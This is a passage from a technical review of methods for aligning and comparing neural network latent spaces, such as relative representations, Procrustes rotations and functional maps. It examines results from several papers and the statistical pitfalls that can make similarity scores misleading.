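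An MRR of 0.99 from five anchors is remarkable, but the method uses more information than those five pairs provide. Both sets of links cover the same 2,000 words, so every word has a counterpart, although the method is given only five of these pairs. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't adapted the method to collections that only partly overlap.

All the scores were lower on CUB, the collection of bird photographs. With 50 anchors, MRR was 0.07 for relative representations, 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.24 for a functional map followed by Procrustes. With 250 anchors, the functional map's advantage over Procrustes almost disappeared (0.34 against 0.33), and relative representations scored much lower than both, at 0.14.

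### Matching photographs with captions

*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compared the three approaches on a harder problem. The encoders were DINOv2 for images and MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, for text. Neither had been trained on paired images and captions. Sarkar used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k and averaged the embeddings of each photograph's five captions. The table shows R@1 in percent, with image-to-text retrieval first and text-to-image second in each cell.

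| Anchors | Relative | Procrustes | Functional map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.4, 3.5 | 2.1, 2.0 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| 100 | 13.4, 12.1 | 12.1, 10.8 | 2.2, 1.9 |
| 500 | 26.6, 26.7 | 55.5, 54.4 | 4.3, 6.1 |

CLIP, which trained on 400 million image–text pairs, scored 79.5 for image-to-text retrieval. Procrustes with 500 pairs appears to come surprisingly close.

Sarkar used a single random seed, and relative representations with 100 anchors led by only 13 photographs out of 1,000, so another draw of anchors could easily reverse that lead. Sarkar also put Procrustes at a disadvantage by cutting DINOv2's 768 coordinates to 384 to match MiniLM, while the relative method could use all 768.

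A bigger problem is that the anchors may have been among the test items. Sarkar scored retrieval over all 1,000 pairs and doesn't mention excluding the anchors. If they were included, they made up 2%, 10% and 50% of the test, which is suspiciously close to the Procrustes scores of 2.1%, 12.1% and 55.5%. If Procrustes matched every anchor correctly, it scored only 0.1%, 2.3% and 11% on the remaining photographs.

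A rotation can match anchors in this way without any real similarity between the networks. For any $k$ perpendicular unit vectors in one space and any $k$ in another of the same dimension, some rotation or reflection carries the first set exactly onto the second. Real anchors aren't perpendicular, but in 384 dimensions a rotation still has a lot of freedom to fit 100 of them. It can't generally fit 500 arbitrary pairs exactly, so the score on other photographs could be higher than 11%. The relative method would also gain something from the overlap, since each anchor has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself in both networks. The gain would be limited, because the method's score of 26.6% means it missed many of the anchors if they were in the test.

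The poor results for functional maps contrast sharply with those on word vectors. Functional maps assume that two spaces preserve each other's distances, and Sarkar attributes the poor results to the image and text spaces not doing so. The two sets of eigenvalues were similar, so the spaces had about the same mix of smooth and rough patterns, but the patterns did not correspond. On average, less than 5% of the weight in each row of $C$ was on the matching pattern, compared with over 70% in typical matches between 3D shapes.

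Differences in implementation could also matter. Sarkar linked each item to 15 neighbours and compared items by their mixtures of patterns. Fumero and colleagues used 300 neighbours and then fitted a rotation to the matches, which raised MRR on words from 0.85 to 0.99.

### Why Procrustes overtakes relative representations

Sarkar suggests that relative representations make better use of few anchors because they don't have to estimate a rotation, and that Procrustes overtakes them once there are enough anchors to determine the rotation well. In terms of the implicit map derived earlier, $\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B} = USV^\top$, Procrustes gives every matched pair of directions the same weight, while the relative method weights each pair by its singular value $s_i$.

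With $k$ anchors, at most $k$ singular values are nonzero. So 100 anchors in 384 dimensions provide no information about at least 284 directions in each space. A full Procrustes rotation still has to pair these directions, and it gives the arbitrary pairs the same weight as the informative ones. The relative method gives the arbitrary pairs zero weight, and gives little weight to directions with small singular values, which the anchors determine poorly. This agrees with Sarkar's explanation and makes it more specific.

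The same weights become a disadvantage when anchors are plentiful. As $k$ grows, $\mathbf{A}^\top\mathbf{B}/k$ approaches a fixed matrix, the average of $ab^\top$ over all matched pairs. More anchors reduce its random error, but the weights stay uneven if the embeddings are anisotropic. Relative representations therefore still give little weight to fine distinctions in low-variance directions, even when the anchors determine those directions well, whereas Procrustes gives them full weight. This would explain why, on words, increasing the anchors from 150 to 300 improved relative representations only from 0.84 to 0.90 but improved Procrustes from 0.82 to 0.97.

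This explanation is an inference from the algebra. Removing the arbitrary directions from the Procrustes map would test it, and should erase much of the relative method's lead when there are few anchors. The word vectors are better evidence for the crossover than Flickr30k, because the gap is wide on both sides of the crossover and the test covers thousands of words that were not used in the fit. On Flickr30k, the rise from 12.1% to 55.5% could come largely from the anchors themselves.

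### Practical costs

A decoder for relative representations needs training only once per task and then works with any encoder that has matching anchors, which is convenient when encoders change often. Inverse relative projection avoids even that training, and it doesn't require putting both networks' embeddings in one place to fit a map.

Comparing many networks doesn't require a separate map for every pair. With ten networks, one can serve as a hub, and fitting nine rotations to it replaces fitting 45 separate maps. A rotation is easy to reverse, so representations can be translated between any two networks through the hub, though the errors of the two maps may add up. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) goes further and places three or more models in one shared space.

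Relative representations can compare spaces of different dimensions directly, and learned maps can handle the difference by padding with zeros or using a rectangular matrix. Cutting coordinates, as Sarkar did, is the least attractive option because it discards information before the map is fitted, although an orthogonal map from a larger space to a smaller one must lose some directions anyway.

The number of pairs matters most when the networks handle different kinds of data. According to *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026), anchor-relative methods work with a few hundred anchors within one kind of data, but have so far relied on far more pairs to connect images with text. Fitted maps can also require many pairs. For one difficult combination of image and text encoders in *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), orthogonal fitting needed 1,000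 pairs to match a method that used no pairs but drew on a collection of encoders.

Relative methods can also keep improving with more data if they learn their anchors. In *ReLATE* (2026), which aligns images and text with learned anchors, performance improved as the number of pairs grew from 1,000 to 82,000, and retrieval still gained 4 points over the last 32,000. So the levelling-off seen with random anchors doesn't happen with every method that uses relative coordinates. But learning the anchors makes the method more complex, because random anchors require no fitting.

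A more flexible map is more likely to create the agreement it is supposed to measure. Lähner and Moeller also tried a small neural network as the map. For codes of 30 numbers, its best error was 0.493 when they fitted it to the entire training set, almost the same as the linear map's 0.492. With 300 anchors it was 0.611, compared with 0.494 for the linear map, because the network fitted the anchors without generalising to new images. Anyone who uses a fitted map to judge similarity therefore has to score it on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Fitting the same kind of map to deliberately mismatched pairs would also help, because the resulting score can't come from a correspondence between individual inputs.

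## Relative representations used in other systems

Besides Hüttebräucker and colleagues' communication channel, systems that label images, combine language models and drive simulated cars also use relative representations. How closely the networks' representations must match depends on the task. Finding one photograph's caption among thousands requires them to match for individual images, while picking one of ten labels or five driving commands may only require them to match for broad groups.

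### Labelling images through captioned examples

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give them a shared space. *ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) instead connects two separately trained, frozen encoders through 1.6 million captioned images from the web, which serve as anchor pairs. It represents a new image by its cosine similarities to the 1.6 million images, and a new text by its cosine similarities to their captions.

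To classify an image, Norelli and colleagues write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a triumphal arch", and choose the caption whose list of similarities is most similar to the image's list. Most of the 1.6 million entries in each list are weak similarities to unrelated items, which together would outweigh the few strong ones. The researchers therefore set all but the 800 largest entries in each list to zero and raise those 800 to the eighth power. A similarity of 0.85 then counts 8.5 times as much as one of 0.65, instead of 1.3 times.

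Apart from the scaling of each list to length 1, the score for an image $x$ and a caption $y$ is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,N(x)\cap N(y)} \cos(x,x_i)^8\,\cos(y,y_i)^8,$$

where $N(x)$ contains the 800 stored images most similar to $x$, and $N(y)$ the 800 stored captions most similar to $y$. This is closer to a vote among nearest neighbours than to a comparison of two whole spaces. It works if similar images have similar captions. The two encoders could disagree completely about the angles between unrelated items, because those angles never enter the sum.

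Norelli and colleagues checked this condition on 10,000 captioned images. For each one, they found the 1,000 most similar images out of 100,000. The captions of those images were more similar to the original caption than captions in general were, but only by an average of 0.098 in cosine similarity. This local agreement is weak, and the method relies on combining many neighbours.

The table shows accuracy in percent. LiT is a method that trains a text encoder to match a frozen image encoder.

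| System | Captioned images | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6 | 68.7 | 88.9 |
| CLIP | 15 million | 31.3 | – | – |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9 | – | – |
| ASIF, image encoder trained with labels | 1.6 million | 60.9 | 50.2 | 81.5 |
| ASIF, image encoder trained without labels | 1.6 million | 53.0 | 46.5 | 74.7 |

ASIF's 60.9% accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes is impressive for two encoders that never trained together, but the image encoder had been trained on ImageNet's own labels. It already separated the test classes, so the captioned images were needed only to attach names to them. The smaller CLIP did not have this advantage. The image encoder's training has a large effect on the result. With a different image encoder, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, ASIF's accuracy rose to 63.3% on CIFAR-100 and fell to 55.4% on ImageNet.

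The captioned images influence the system only through their stored embeddings. Adding a pair requires running the two encoders once and storing the results. Deleting a pair's embeddings removes all of its influence except anything the encoders learned from it in their own training. One can also look up the pairs behind a prediction. For one photograph of a triumphal arch, the second most similar stored image had a caption about AC Milan's players celebrating on a bus. Deleting that faulty pair takes seconds, whereas removing its influence from CLIP would require retraining or an approximate unlearning method.

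Norelli and colleagues demonstrate the editing on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. Accuracy rose from 29.4% to about 82% after they added 100 EuroSAT images with captions that named the class. CLIP scored 54.1% without such examples. The gain is useful in practice, but it is little evidence of what images and text have in common, because the new images resemble the test images and their captions contain the class names. The system can therefore act as an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier inside the image encoder's space.

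Because the method avoids training, each prediction takes more computation. With embeddings of 768 numbers, comparing one new image with all the stored ones takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, and storing both halves of the collection at 32 bits per number takes about 10 gigabytes. Norelli and colleagues report that their unoptimised version takes less than twice as long as CLIP. They suggest compressing the embeddings and indexing them to avoid a full search, but did not test this at scale. They also acknowledge that CLIP and LiT do better when pairs are plentiful and the resources needed for training don't matter.

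### Learned anchors and individual captions

*ReLATE* tests ASIF-style anchors on finding the caption that belongs to a photograph, or the reverse, a task that needs more than class names. The frozen encoders were DINOv2 for images and a RoBERTa model for text, and the paired data were 82,783 captioned photographs from COCO.

Both encoders produce a vector for each token, which is an image patch or a piece of a word. The table compares fixed anchors, which are embeddings of real pairs, with learned ones. The fixed-anchor method processes the similarities as ASIF does. Classification scores are the average accuracy on five datasets, and retrieval scores are the average R@1 on two datasets in both directions.

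| Anchors | How token similarities combine | Classification | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 fixed | Plain average | 29.0 | 3.9 |
| 82,783 fixed | Plain average | 43.9 | 17.1 |
| 512 learned | Plain average | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| 512 learned | Weighted for each anchor | 51.2 | 59.2 |

With plain averaging, replacing all the fixed anchors with 512 learned ones adds 6 points to classification and 31 points to retrieval. The two encoders' original similarities agree well enough for identifying many categories, but they match individual photographs with their captions only loosely. The fixed anchors still carry some information about individual scenes, since their retrieval score of 17.1% is far above chance, which is at most about 0.1% with these candidate pools.

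A learned anchor is a vector set by training, not the embedding of an input. The image space and the text space each have 512 anchors, and the two sets start out random and unrelated. Training adjusts both sets so that a photograph's relative representation resembles that of its own caption and differs from those of other captions. The encoders stay frozen, so training changes only about a million parameters.

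Most methods average the tokens before comparing anything, which blends the dog, the bicycle and the street into one vector. ReLATE compares each token $z_u$ with each anchor $a_k$ first, and only then combines the similarities:

$$p_k = \sum_u \alpha_{uk}\cos(z_u,a_k), \qquad \alpha_{uk} = \frac{\exp\!\big(\cos(z_u,a_k)/0.03\big)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\!\big(\cos(z_{u'},a_k)/0.03\big)}.$$

A patch with a cosine 0.1 higher than another's gets 28 times the weight. An anchor that responds to dogs therefore takes its value almost entirely from the patches that show a dog. This weighting adds 11 points to retrieval with learned anchors, but with 82,783 fixed anchors it lowers retrieval from 17.1% to 10.6%. *ReLATE* attributes the drop to the fact that a fixed anchor represents a whole photograph or caption, so there is no single concept for the weights to pick out.

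The retrieval scores are the strongest evidence in any of these systems that individual items match, but they depend on fitting the anchors. With plain averaging, the entry for an anchor is $a_k^\top \bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the unit-length tokens and $a_k$ has length 1. The 512 anchors are then the rows of a fitted matrix, with separate matrices for images and text. A retrieval score of 48.3% therefore shows that training can find directions in which the two encoders represent individual scenes similarly, but not that their original angles match. The results with fixed anchors suggest that the angles mostly don't match.

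### Averaging the predictions of language models

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, choosing one, and repeating. Averaging the probabilities of several models can improve the choice, but models often have different vocabularies. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and InternLM has 103,168, and they share only 22,566. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, therefore average the predictions in relative coordinates. Their method, DEEPEN, works as follows:

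1. Use the tokens that all the models share as anchors.
2. In each model, compute the cosine of every token's embedding with every anchor's embedding. Apply a softmax to each token's list, so that its entries are positive and sum to 1. The lists form the rows of a matrix $\hat R$.
3. At each step of generation, multiply each model's probabilities $p$ by its own matrix. The result, $r = p\hat R$, is the average of the tokens' lists, weighted by their probabilities.
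4. Average the models' results to get $\bar r$.
5. Choose one model as the main model. Start from its own probabilities and adjust them by gradient descent for five steps, so that $p\hat R$ moves closer to $\bar r$. Pick the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The softmax in step 2 helps distinguish isolated tokens. More than 30% of tokens have no neighbour with a cosine above 0.3, so without it their lists are close to zero and hard to tell apart. On MMLU exam questions, leaving out the softmax lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 60.7%, slightly below the best single model.

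The search in step 5 can't recover a unique answer. Before the softmax, the matrix of cosines has a rank no higher than the embedding dimension, which is a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Many different sets of probabilities therefore have the same relative representation. The softmax also flattens the lists. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no entry can be more than about 7.4 times another, and with some 20,000 anchors every list is nearly uniform.

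Huang and colleagues found that the search never quite reaches its target, and that accuracy falls if it runs for too long. Stopping early keeps the main model's prediction, adjusted slightly by the other models. Rough agreement between embeddings, rather than an exact match, may be enough to choose the next token because the main model has already narrowed down the thousands of candidates.

The table shows accuracy in percent for pairs of models released in 2023. For each test, Huang and colleagues combined the two best of six models. The baseline, MinED, matches tokens across vocabularies by spelling.

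| Test | Best single model | MinED | DEEPEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.25 | 65.04 | 64.68 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 75.81 | 77.35 | 77.52 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.15 | 78.98 | 78.87 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.90 | 18.50 | 55.42 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74.32 | 72.30 | 75.90 |
| NQ (search queries) | 28.67 | 28.45 | 30.17 |

DEEPEN improves on the best single model in every test, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. On the first three tests, which are multiple choice, its scores differ by less than 0.4 points from those of a method that matches tokens by spelling. That method uses no embeddings, so the gains on these three tests come from combining two models and are not evidence of shared geometry.

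The other tests require written answers and are more informative. Matching by spelling can produce broken words, such as "assachusetts", and it ruined the mathematics answers. DEEPEN avoided this. But with four models, MinED scored 56.56 on GSM8K and DEEPEN 56.18, while a majority vote over the models' answers scored 63.15. The main comparison also lacks an obvious control, averaging the probabilities over the shared tokens alone, so it is unclear how much the relative coordinates contribute.

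### Exchanging parts of driving agents

In reinforcement learning, a network learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) splits each network into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which chooses the action, then joins encoders and controllers from separate training runs. In the main test, CarRacing, a network views a track from above and chooses one of five commands: left, right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The versions of the game differ in grass colour, camera distance or driving task.

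There is no ready dataset to supply anchors. The researchers made their own by replaying the same actions in two versions of the game from the same random start, or by recolouring the frames. Because end-to-end training keeps moving the anchors' embeddings, R3L blends new ones with old ones to slow the change. (The printed formula gives the new embeddings a weight of 0.999, which would hardly slow anything, so the two weights are probably the wrong way round.)

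A year later, in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, the same group (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) instead trained ordinary networks and fitted an affine map between their latent spaces on paired frames. The table compares average scores in the game. The first four rows are averages over encoders trained on green, red and blue grass. The last row joins an encoder trained with a distant camera to controllers trained with the normal camera.

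| Change | Own controller, absolute | Own controller, R3L | Stitched, no conversion | Stitched, R3L | Stitched, fitted map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass colour or seed only | 845 | 813 | 93 | 792 | 819 |
| Commands in a different order | 879 | 874 | 127 | 792 | 839 |
| No "do nothing" command | 889 | 862 | 203 | 823 | 814 |
| Slow driving | 996 | 624 | 109 | 436 | 778 |
| Distant camera | 872 | 820 | 73 | 575 | 718 |

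When only the grass colour or the random seed changes, R3L keeps 97% of the score it gets without stitching. Separately trained encoders must therefore arrange views of the road in much the same way relative to the anchor frames. Their representations of each frame don't have to match closely, because the controller only chooses among five commands and can often correct a small mistake in the next frame.

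Much of the drop in the slow-driving score comes before stitching, when training with relative representations lowers the score from 996 to 624. Stitching then keeps 70% of the score with R3L and 78% with the fitted map, a much smaller difference than the one between the final scores. The stitched scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation above 400 for two of the three encoders, so some stitched networks must have driven well while others hardly progressed.

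The distant camera is a better test of how far the similarity extends, because the network trains well with relative representations and its score drops only after stitching, by 30%, compared with about 18% for the fitted map. A distant view shows more of the track in less detail, so the two encoders receive different information, and neither method can recover information missing from an encoder's input.

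A second game, LunarLander, requires the network to land a spacecraft. Ricciardi and colleagues could not train networks for it with R3L. Ordinary networks joined by a fitted map scored better than those joined without one, but much worse than networks with their own controllers. The researchers suggest that even a slight mismatch can send the craft off course and make it crash. The amount of agreement a controller needs thus depends on how easily small errors cause failure in the task, as well as on the number of actions.

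R3L shortens training. In CarRacing, four visual versions and four tasks make 16 combinations, which would take 52 hours to train separately. With R3L, 13 hours of training produces one encoder for each visual version and one controller for each task. That saves 39 hours, although Ricciardi and colleagues report a saving of 88 hours.

### Reading and transferring concepts

Interpretability researchers try to identify what a network's internal numbers represent. Fixed anchors help because each coordinate measures similarity to a known input, so ASIF's users can trace a label to particular photographs. Learned anchors have no built-in meaning, but some acquire one. One of ReLATE's anchors responded to dogs in four scenes and to the word "dog" in their captions, and another did the same for bicycles.

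Those examples were hand-picked, but a broader count supports them. For 45.5% of COCO photographs, the same anchor responded most strongly to both the photograph and its caption, compared with 0.9% for mismatched captions. On Flickr30k, the figures were 27.9% and 1.2%. An anchor's meaning therefore often carries over from images to text, as the training encourages, but for most pairs the strongest anchors differ.

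Another possible use is transferring a concept from one language model to another. A linear probe is a direction $w$ for which $w^\top e$ measures how strongly an embedding $e$ expresses a concept, such as toxicity. A steering vector is a direction $v$ that researchers add to the embedding to strengthen or weaken the concept in the model's output. Maiorca includes work on steering language models in his thesis, but groups it with direct translation rather than relative representations.

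The definitions indicate what relative coordinates could do here. (This is a derivation and not an experimental result.) Let the rows of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ hold the paired anchor embeddings in models A and B, this time without rescaling them to length 1. A probe $w$ in model A gives the anchors the scores $\mathbf{A}w$. The probe in model B that best reproduces those scores is

$$w' = \mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}\,w.$$

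Here $\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}$ is the matrix from inverse relative projection, which equals $(T^{-1})^\top$ when an invertible linear map $T$ turns A's embeddings into B's and the anchors span the space. In that case,

$$w'^\top(Te) = w^\top T^{-1}Te = w^\top e$$

for every embedding $e$. The transferred probe gives the right score on every input, even if $T$ stretches the space.

A steering vector transforms like an embedding, so it should become $Tv$. If $T$ stretches the first axis tenfold, the vector $(1,1)$ should become $(10,1)$. The matrix $\mathbf{B}^+\mathbf{A}$ gives $(0.1,1)$ instead, which points about 79 degrees away. A probe could therefore transfer perfectly between two models whose angles differ greatly, but a steering vector transferred by the same method would steer the second model in the wrong direction.

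## Whether a high score means similar networks

Two networks can be similar in several respects, and three of them matter for interpreting a score:

- The networks give individual inputs the same neighbours.
- They make the same information available to a decoder.
- They carry out the same computation, meaning that they rely on the same features of the input and combine them in the same way.

Networks can agree in one of these respects without agreeing in the others. Rescaling a ReLU unit and compensating in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change which inputs are neighbours in the unit's layer. Conversely, if every 7 in a set of images has a blue background, a network that recognises blue can group those images in exactly the same way as one that recognises the shape of a 7, although the two computations have little in common.

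The table shows how well a high value of each score supports each kind of similarity.

| Score | Same neighbours | Same information | Same computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine between lists | Weak, unless mismatched inputs score much lower | Weak, for the same reason | Very weak |
| R@1 and MRR | Strong for the closest match | Strong for whatever tells the inputs apart | Weak |
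| Neighbourhood overlap | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Stitched accuracy | Weak within a class | Strong, but only for the decoder's task | Weak |

Every entry in the last column is weak because each score compares embeddings of a particular set of inputs, and different computations can give the same results on those inputs.

### Similarity and accuracy on Cora

Moschella and colleagues used the average cosine to compare about 2,000 graph networks with one reference network. All the networks sorted the publications in Cora by topic. The reference trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached good validation accuracy. The others trained for 10, 30 or 50 epochs and differed in random seed, depth, dropout, activation functions, optimiser, learning rate and type of graph layer.

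The researchers trained the networks with absolute representations, then converted the embeddings to relative representations using the same 300 random anchors. Each network's similarity score was the average cosine between its relative representations and the reference network's.

The more accurate networks tended to be more similar to the reference. Accuracy and similarity also rose together during training, with a mean Pearson correlation of 0.955 among networks whose best validation accuracy was at least 0.5. Moschella and colleagues conclude that similarity to a good reference is a remarkably good proxy for performance. Computing the similarity requires no labels, so it could be useful for monitoring training, although selecting a good reference and excluding the failed networks both required labels.

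The correlation between the score and accuracy is weak evidence that the score measures similarity, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate strongly. Suppose a network's accuracy after five successive epochs is 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80. The correlation between accuracy and the epoch number is 0.97, even though the epoch number contains no information about the network's latent space.

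The comparison across networks avoids this problem, but two accurate classifiers must agree on many labels simply because both are often right. If the reference has an accuracy of 0.8, a network with the same accuracy must predict the same label on at least 60% of the inputs, while a network with an accuracy of 0.3 can do so on at most 50%. A score that compared only the predicted labels would therefore rise with accuracy too.

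The result also depends partly on the choice of reference. Two poor networks can share the same mistakes, so with a poor reference, the most similar networks could be the least accurate. Some networks also share the reference's activation functions, optimiser and type of graph layer. If those settings work well on Cora, they could raise both accuracy and similarity.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, were more careful about the choice of reference. World models predict how an environment will change after an action. The researchers built several on different frozen image encoders and measured their neighbourhood overlap with one reference model that planned well. They repeated the comparison with two other references and found the same broad pattern, in which models built on vision transformers resembled each other more than they resembled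 one built on a convolutional network.

Similarity to the reference model was partly independent of performance. In a maze task, the reference and a model built on another kind of encoder, SigLIP, succeeded in all trials. Three models built on larger versions of the reference's own encoder succeeded in only 72% to 74% of trials, but they were generally the most similar to the reference. A shared encoder family can therefore affect a similarity score more than performance does.

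A better test on Cora would compare networks of equal accuracy, use several references, and check whether the score predicts something that accuracy doesn't, such as which publications both networks misclassify.

### Agreement on classes without agreement on images

The cosine baseline in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* shows most clearly that networks can match on classes without matching on individual inputs. On CIFAR-10, stitched accuracy averaged 0.907, but mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averaged only 0.129. The share of images that retrieve their own counterpart first can't exceed MRR, so on average at least 87% failed to do so. The 0.129 is the symmetrised score, which uses the known pairs; the plain MRR was 0.080.

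The stitched average may include encoders paired with their own decoders, but this can't explain the gap. Four encoders give 16 combinations, four of which are such pairs. Even if those four were perfectly accurate, the other 12 would average 0.876.

Both results can hold because one test depends on much larger differences than the other. Suppose each embedding is 0.9 times a class vector plus 0.44 times a vector specific to the image, where all these vectors have unit length and are roughly perpendicular. An image's cosine similarity is then about 0.81 with anchors of its own class and about 0 with other anchors. In 400 dimensions, the image-specific vectors typically change these values by only about 0.01.

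A classifier only needs to distinguish 0.81 from 0. Retrieval has to use the variations of 0.01 to pick out one image among the 1,000 in its class. If each image's individual part is unrelated across the two networks, stitching still works perfectly, but retrieval is no better than guessing within the class.

The real networks share more than class information, because guessing within the correct class would give an MRR of about 0.007, far below their 0.080. Agreement also varies widely between pairs of networks. The standard deviation of the symmetrised MRR, 0.135, is larger than its average, so a few pairs must match individual images fairly well while others hardly match them.

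Stitched accuracy and MRR can rank datasets in opposite orders. Stitched accuracy was much lower on ImageNet (0.549) than on CIFAR-10, but MRR was higher (0.221). ImageNet has far more classes, which makes classification harder, but also means that matching the class alone rules out many more of the candidates. The ImageNet test also used twice as many anchors.

Neighbourhood overlap likewise needs a baseline that accounts for classes. The two ViTs from the original matching experiment shared about two of each image's ten nearest neighbours. If they had agreed only on each image's class, with neighbours drawn at random from that class, they would have shared about 0.05 neighbours per image. Even an overlap of two in ten is therefore about 40 times what class agreement alone would produce.

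### How unrelated networks can score close to 1

A large offset shared by all of a network's embeddings can make unrelated networks look almost identical. Suppose each embedding is $m + u_i$, where $m$ is an offset of length 3 and $u_i$ is a unit vector for input $i$. Let the $u_i$ be nearly perpendicular to one another and to $m$. The cosine between two embeddings is then

$$\frac{(m+u_i)^\top(m+u_j)}{\lVert m+u_i\rVert\,\lVert m+u_j\rVert} \approx \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9.$$

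Every relative representation is therefore close to $(0.9, 0.9, \dots, 0.9)$. A second network with its own offset of length 3 and unrelated vectors $u_i$ produces almost the same relative representations. If all the entries are between 0.88 and 0.92, the cosine between any two relative representations is above 0.999, whether or not they describe the same input.

Retrieval would reveal the problem, because the correct match would rank no higher than the others on average. The Cora study used the average cosine, which does not reveal it. If training changes the size of the offset, this score can rise or fall without any change in how well the networks agree about individual publications.

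Subtracting each network's mean embedding (centring) removes this effect. It leaves roughly the $u_i$, whose cosines are near 0 and vary independently in the two networks, so the average cosine between matching lists falls to about 0.

Including the anchors among the test inputs can also produce a false positive, since each anchor's list has a 1 in the same position in both networks. Suppose two unrelated networks have 768-dimensional embeddings that spread evenly in all directions, and there are 300 anchors. An anchor's two lists have a cosine of about

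$$\frac{1}{1 + 300/768} \approx 0.72,$$

whereas the lists of unrelated inputs have cosines of around 0, give or take 0.06. Retrieval would match almost every anchor correctly even though the networks have nothing in common. Anchors therefore shouldn't count towards a retrieval score.

Some comparisons don't use the pairing of inputs. Sarkar found similar graph eigenvalues for images and text, but each encoder's eigenvalues come from its own neighbour graph. Shuffling the captions would leave these eigenvalues unchanged, so they can't show that a photograph and its caption occupy corresponding places.

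### Shuffled pairs and untrained networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a general correction for chance similarity. It works with any score that has a maximum of 1:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the correct pairs of inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one network, so that each input has a random partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times.
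3. Find the threshold $c$ that only a small share of all these scores exceeds, such as 5%.
4. Rescale the original score to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\ 0\right).$$

For example, if two networks' lists have an average cosine of 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, the calibrated score is 0.4. In the offset example, shuffling hardly changes the score, so the calibrated score is close to 0.

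With relative representations, the baseline should be computed by shuffling the test inputs and leaving the anchors in their correct order, since the question is whether individual inputs match. Shuffling only within each class is stricter because it keeps the agreement about classes in the baseline, so only agreement about individual inputs can raise the score above it.

The size of the correction depends on the measure. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two networks are independent, the expected share of common neighbours is $k'/(n-1)$, for $k'$ neighbours among $n$ inputs. With ten neighbours and 20,000 inputs, this is 0.0005. For CKA, the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For two independent sets of Gaussian embeddings with equal variance in all $d$ directions, the usual formula gives roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.43 with 768 dimensions and 1,000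 inputs. Wider networks can therefore look more similar than narrow ones just because they have more dimensions.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates scores further. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to search and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, a researcher can repeat the search after each shuffle and compare the best real score with the best shuffled ones.

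Shuffling can't show whether the networks' similarity comes from training, because networks with random weights also preserve some structure of their inputs. A random linear layer with 768 outputs roughly preserves the angles between its inputs, with a typical error of no more than about 0.04 in the cosine. Two such layers would have similar relative representations, and probably good retrieval, without any training. Their similarity would be real, but it would come from the images.

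A comparison with untrained networks of the same architecture would measure this effect. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network as a related control for trained stitches, to show how much the stitch itself learns. Li and colleagues did something similar, comparing their world models after one epoch and after ten, as well as the frozen encoders that supplied the input. Neighbourhood overlap was usually lower among the early world models than among the encoders, but often rose again with training, so the later agreement wasn't simply copied from the encoders.

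### What remains after the correction

Gröger and colleagues used their correction to retest the platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. Earlier studies had found support for this using several similarity measures. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared for measures that depend on the whole space, such as CKA. Agreement between networks on which inputs were neighbours remained significant, but agreement on the distances between them did not.

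*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbourhood overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. This measure counts the links shared by the two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

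Agreement on these links remained after calibration and generally grew with model capability, as agreement on neighbours did. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related at both scales, but much less on the distances between them.

The spanning tree reflects global structure less than this suggests. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Each link can connect at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. Two networks could therefore share many links because they agree on many inputs' nearest neighbours.

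To test distances, the researchers gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1,

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_A - \log \tilde D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde D_A$ and $\tilde D_B$ are the link's lengths in the two networks after each network's distances have a common scale. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. As $\tau$ fell from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, the scores dropped and the trend with capability flattened.

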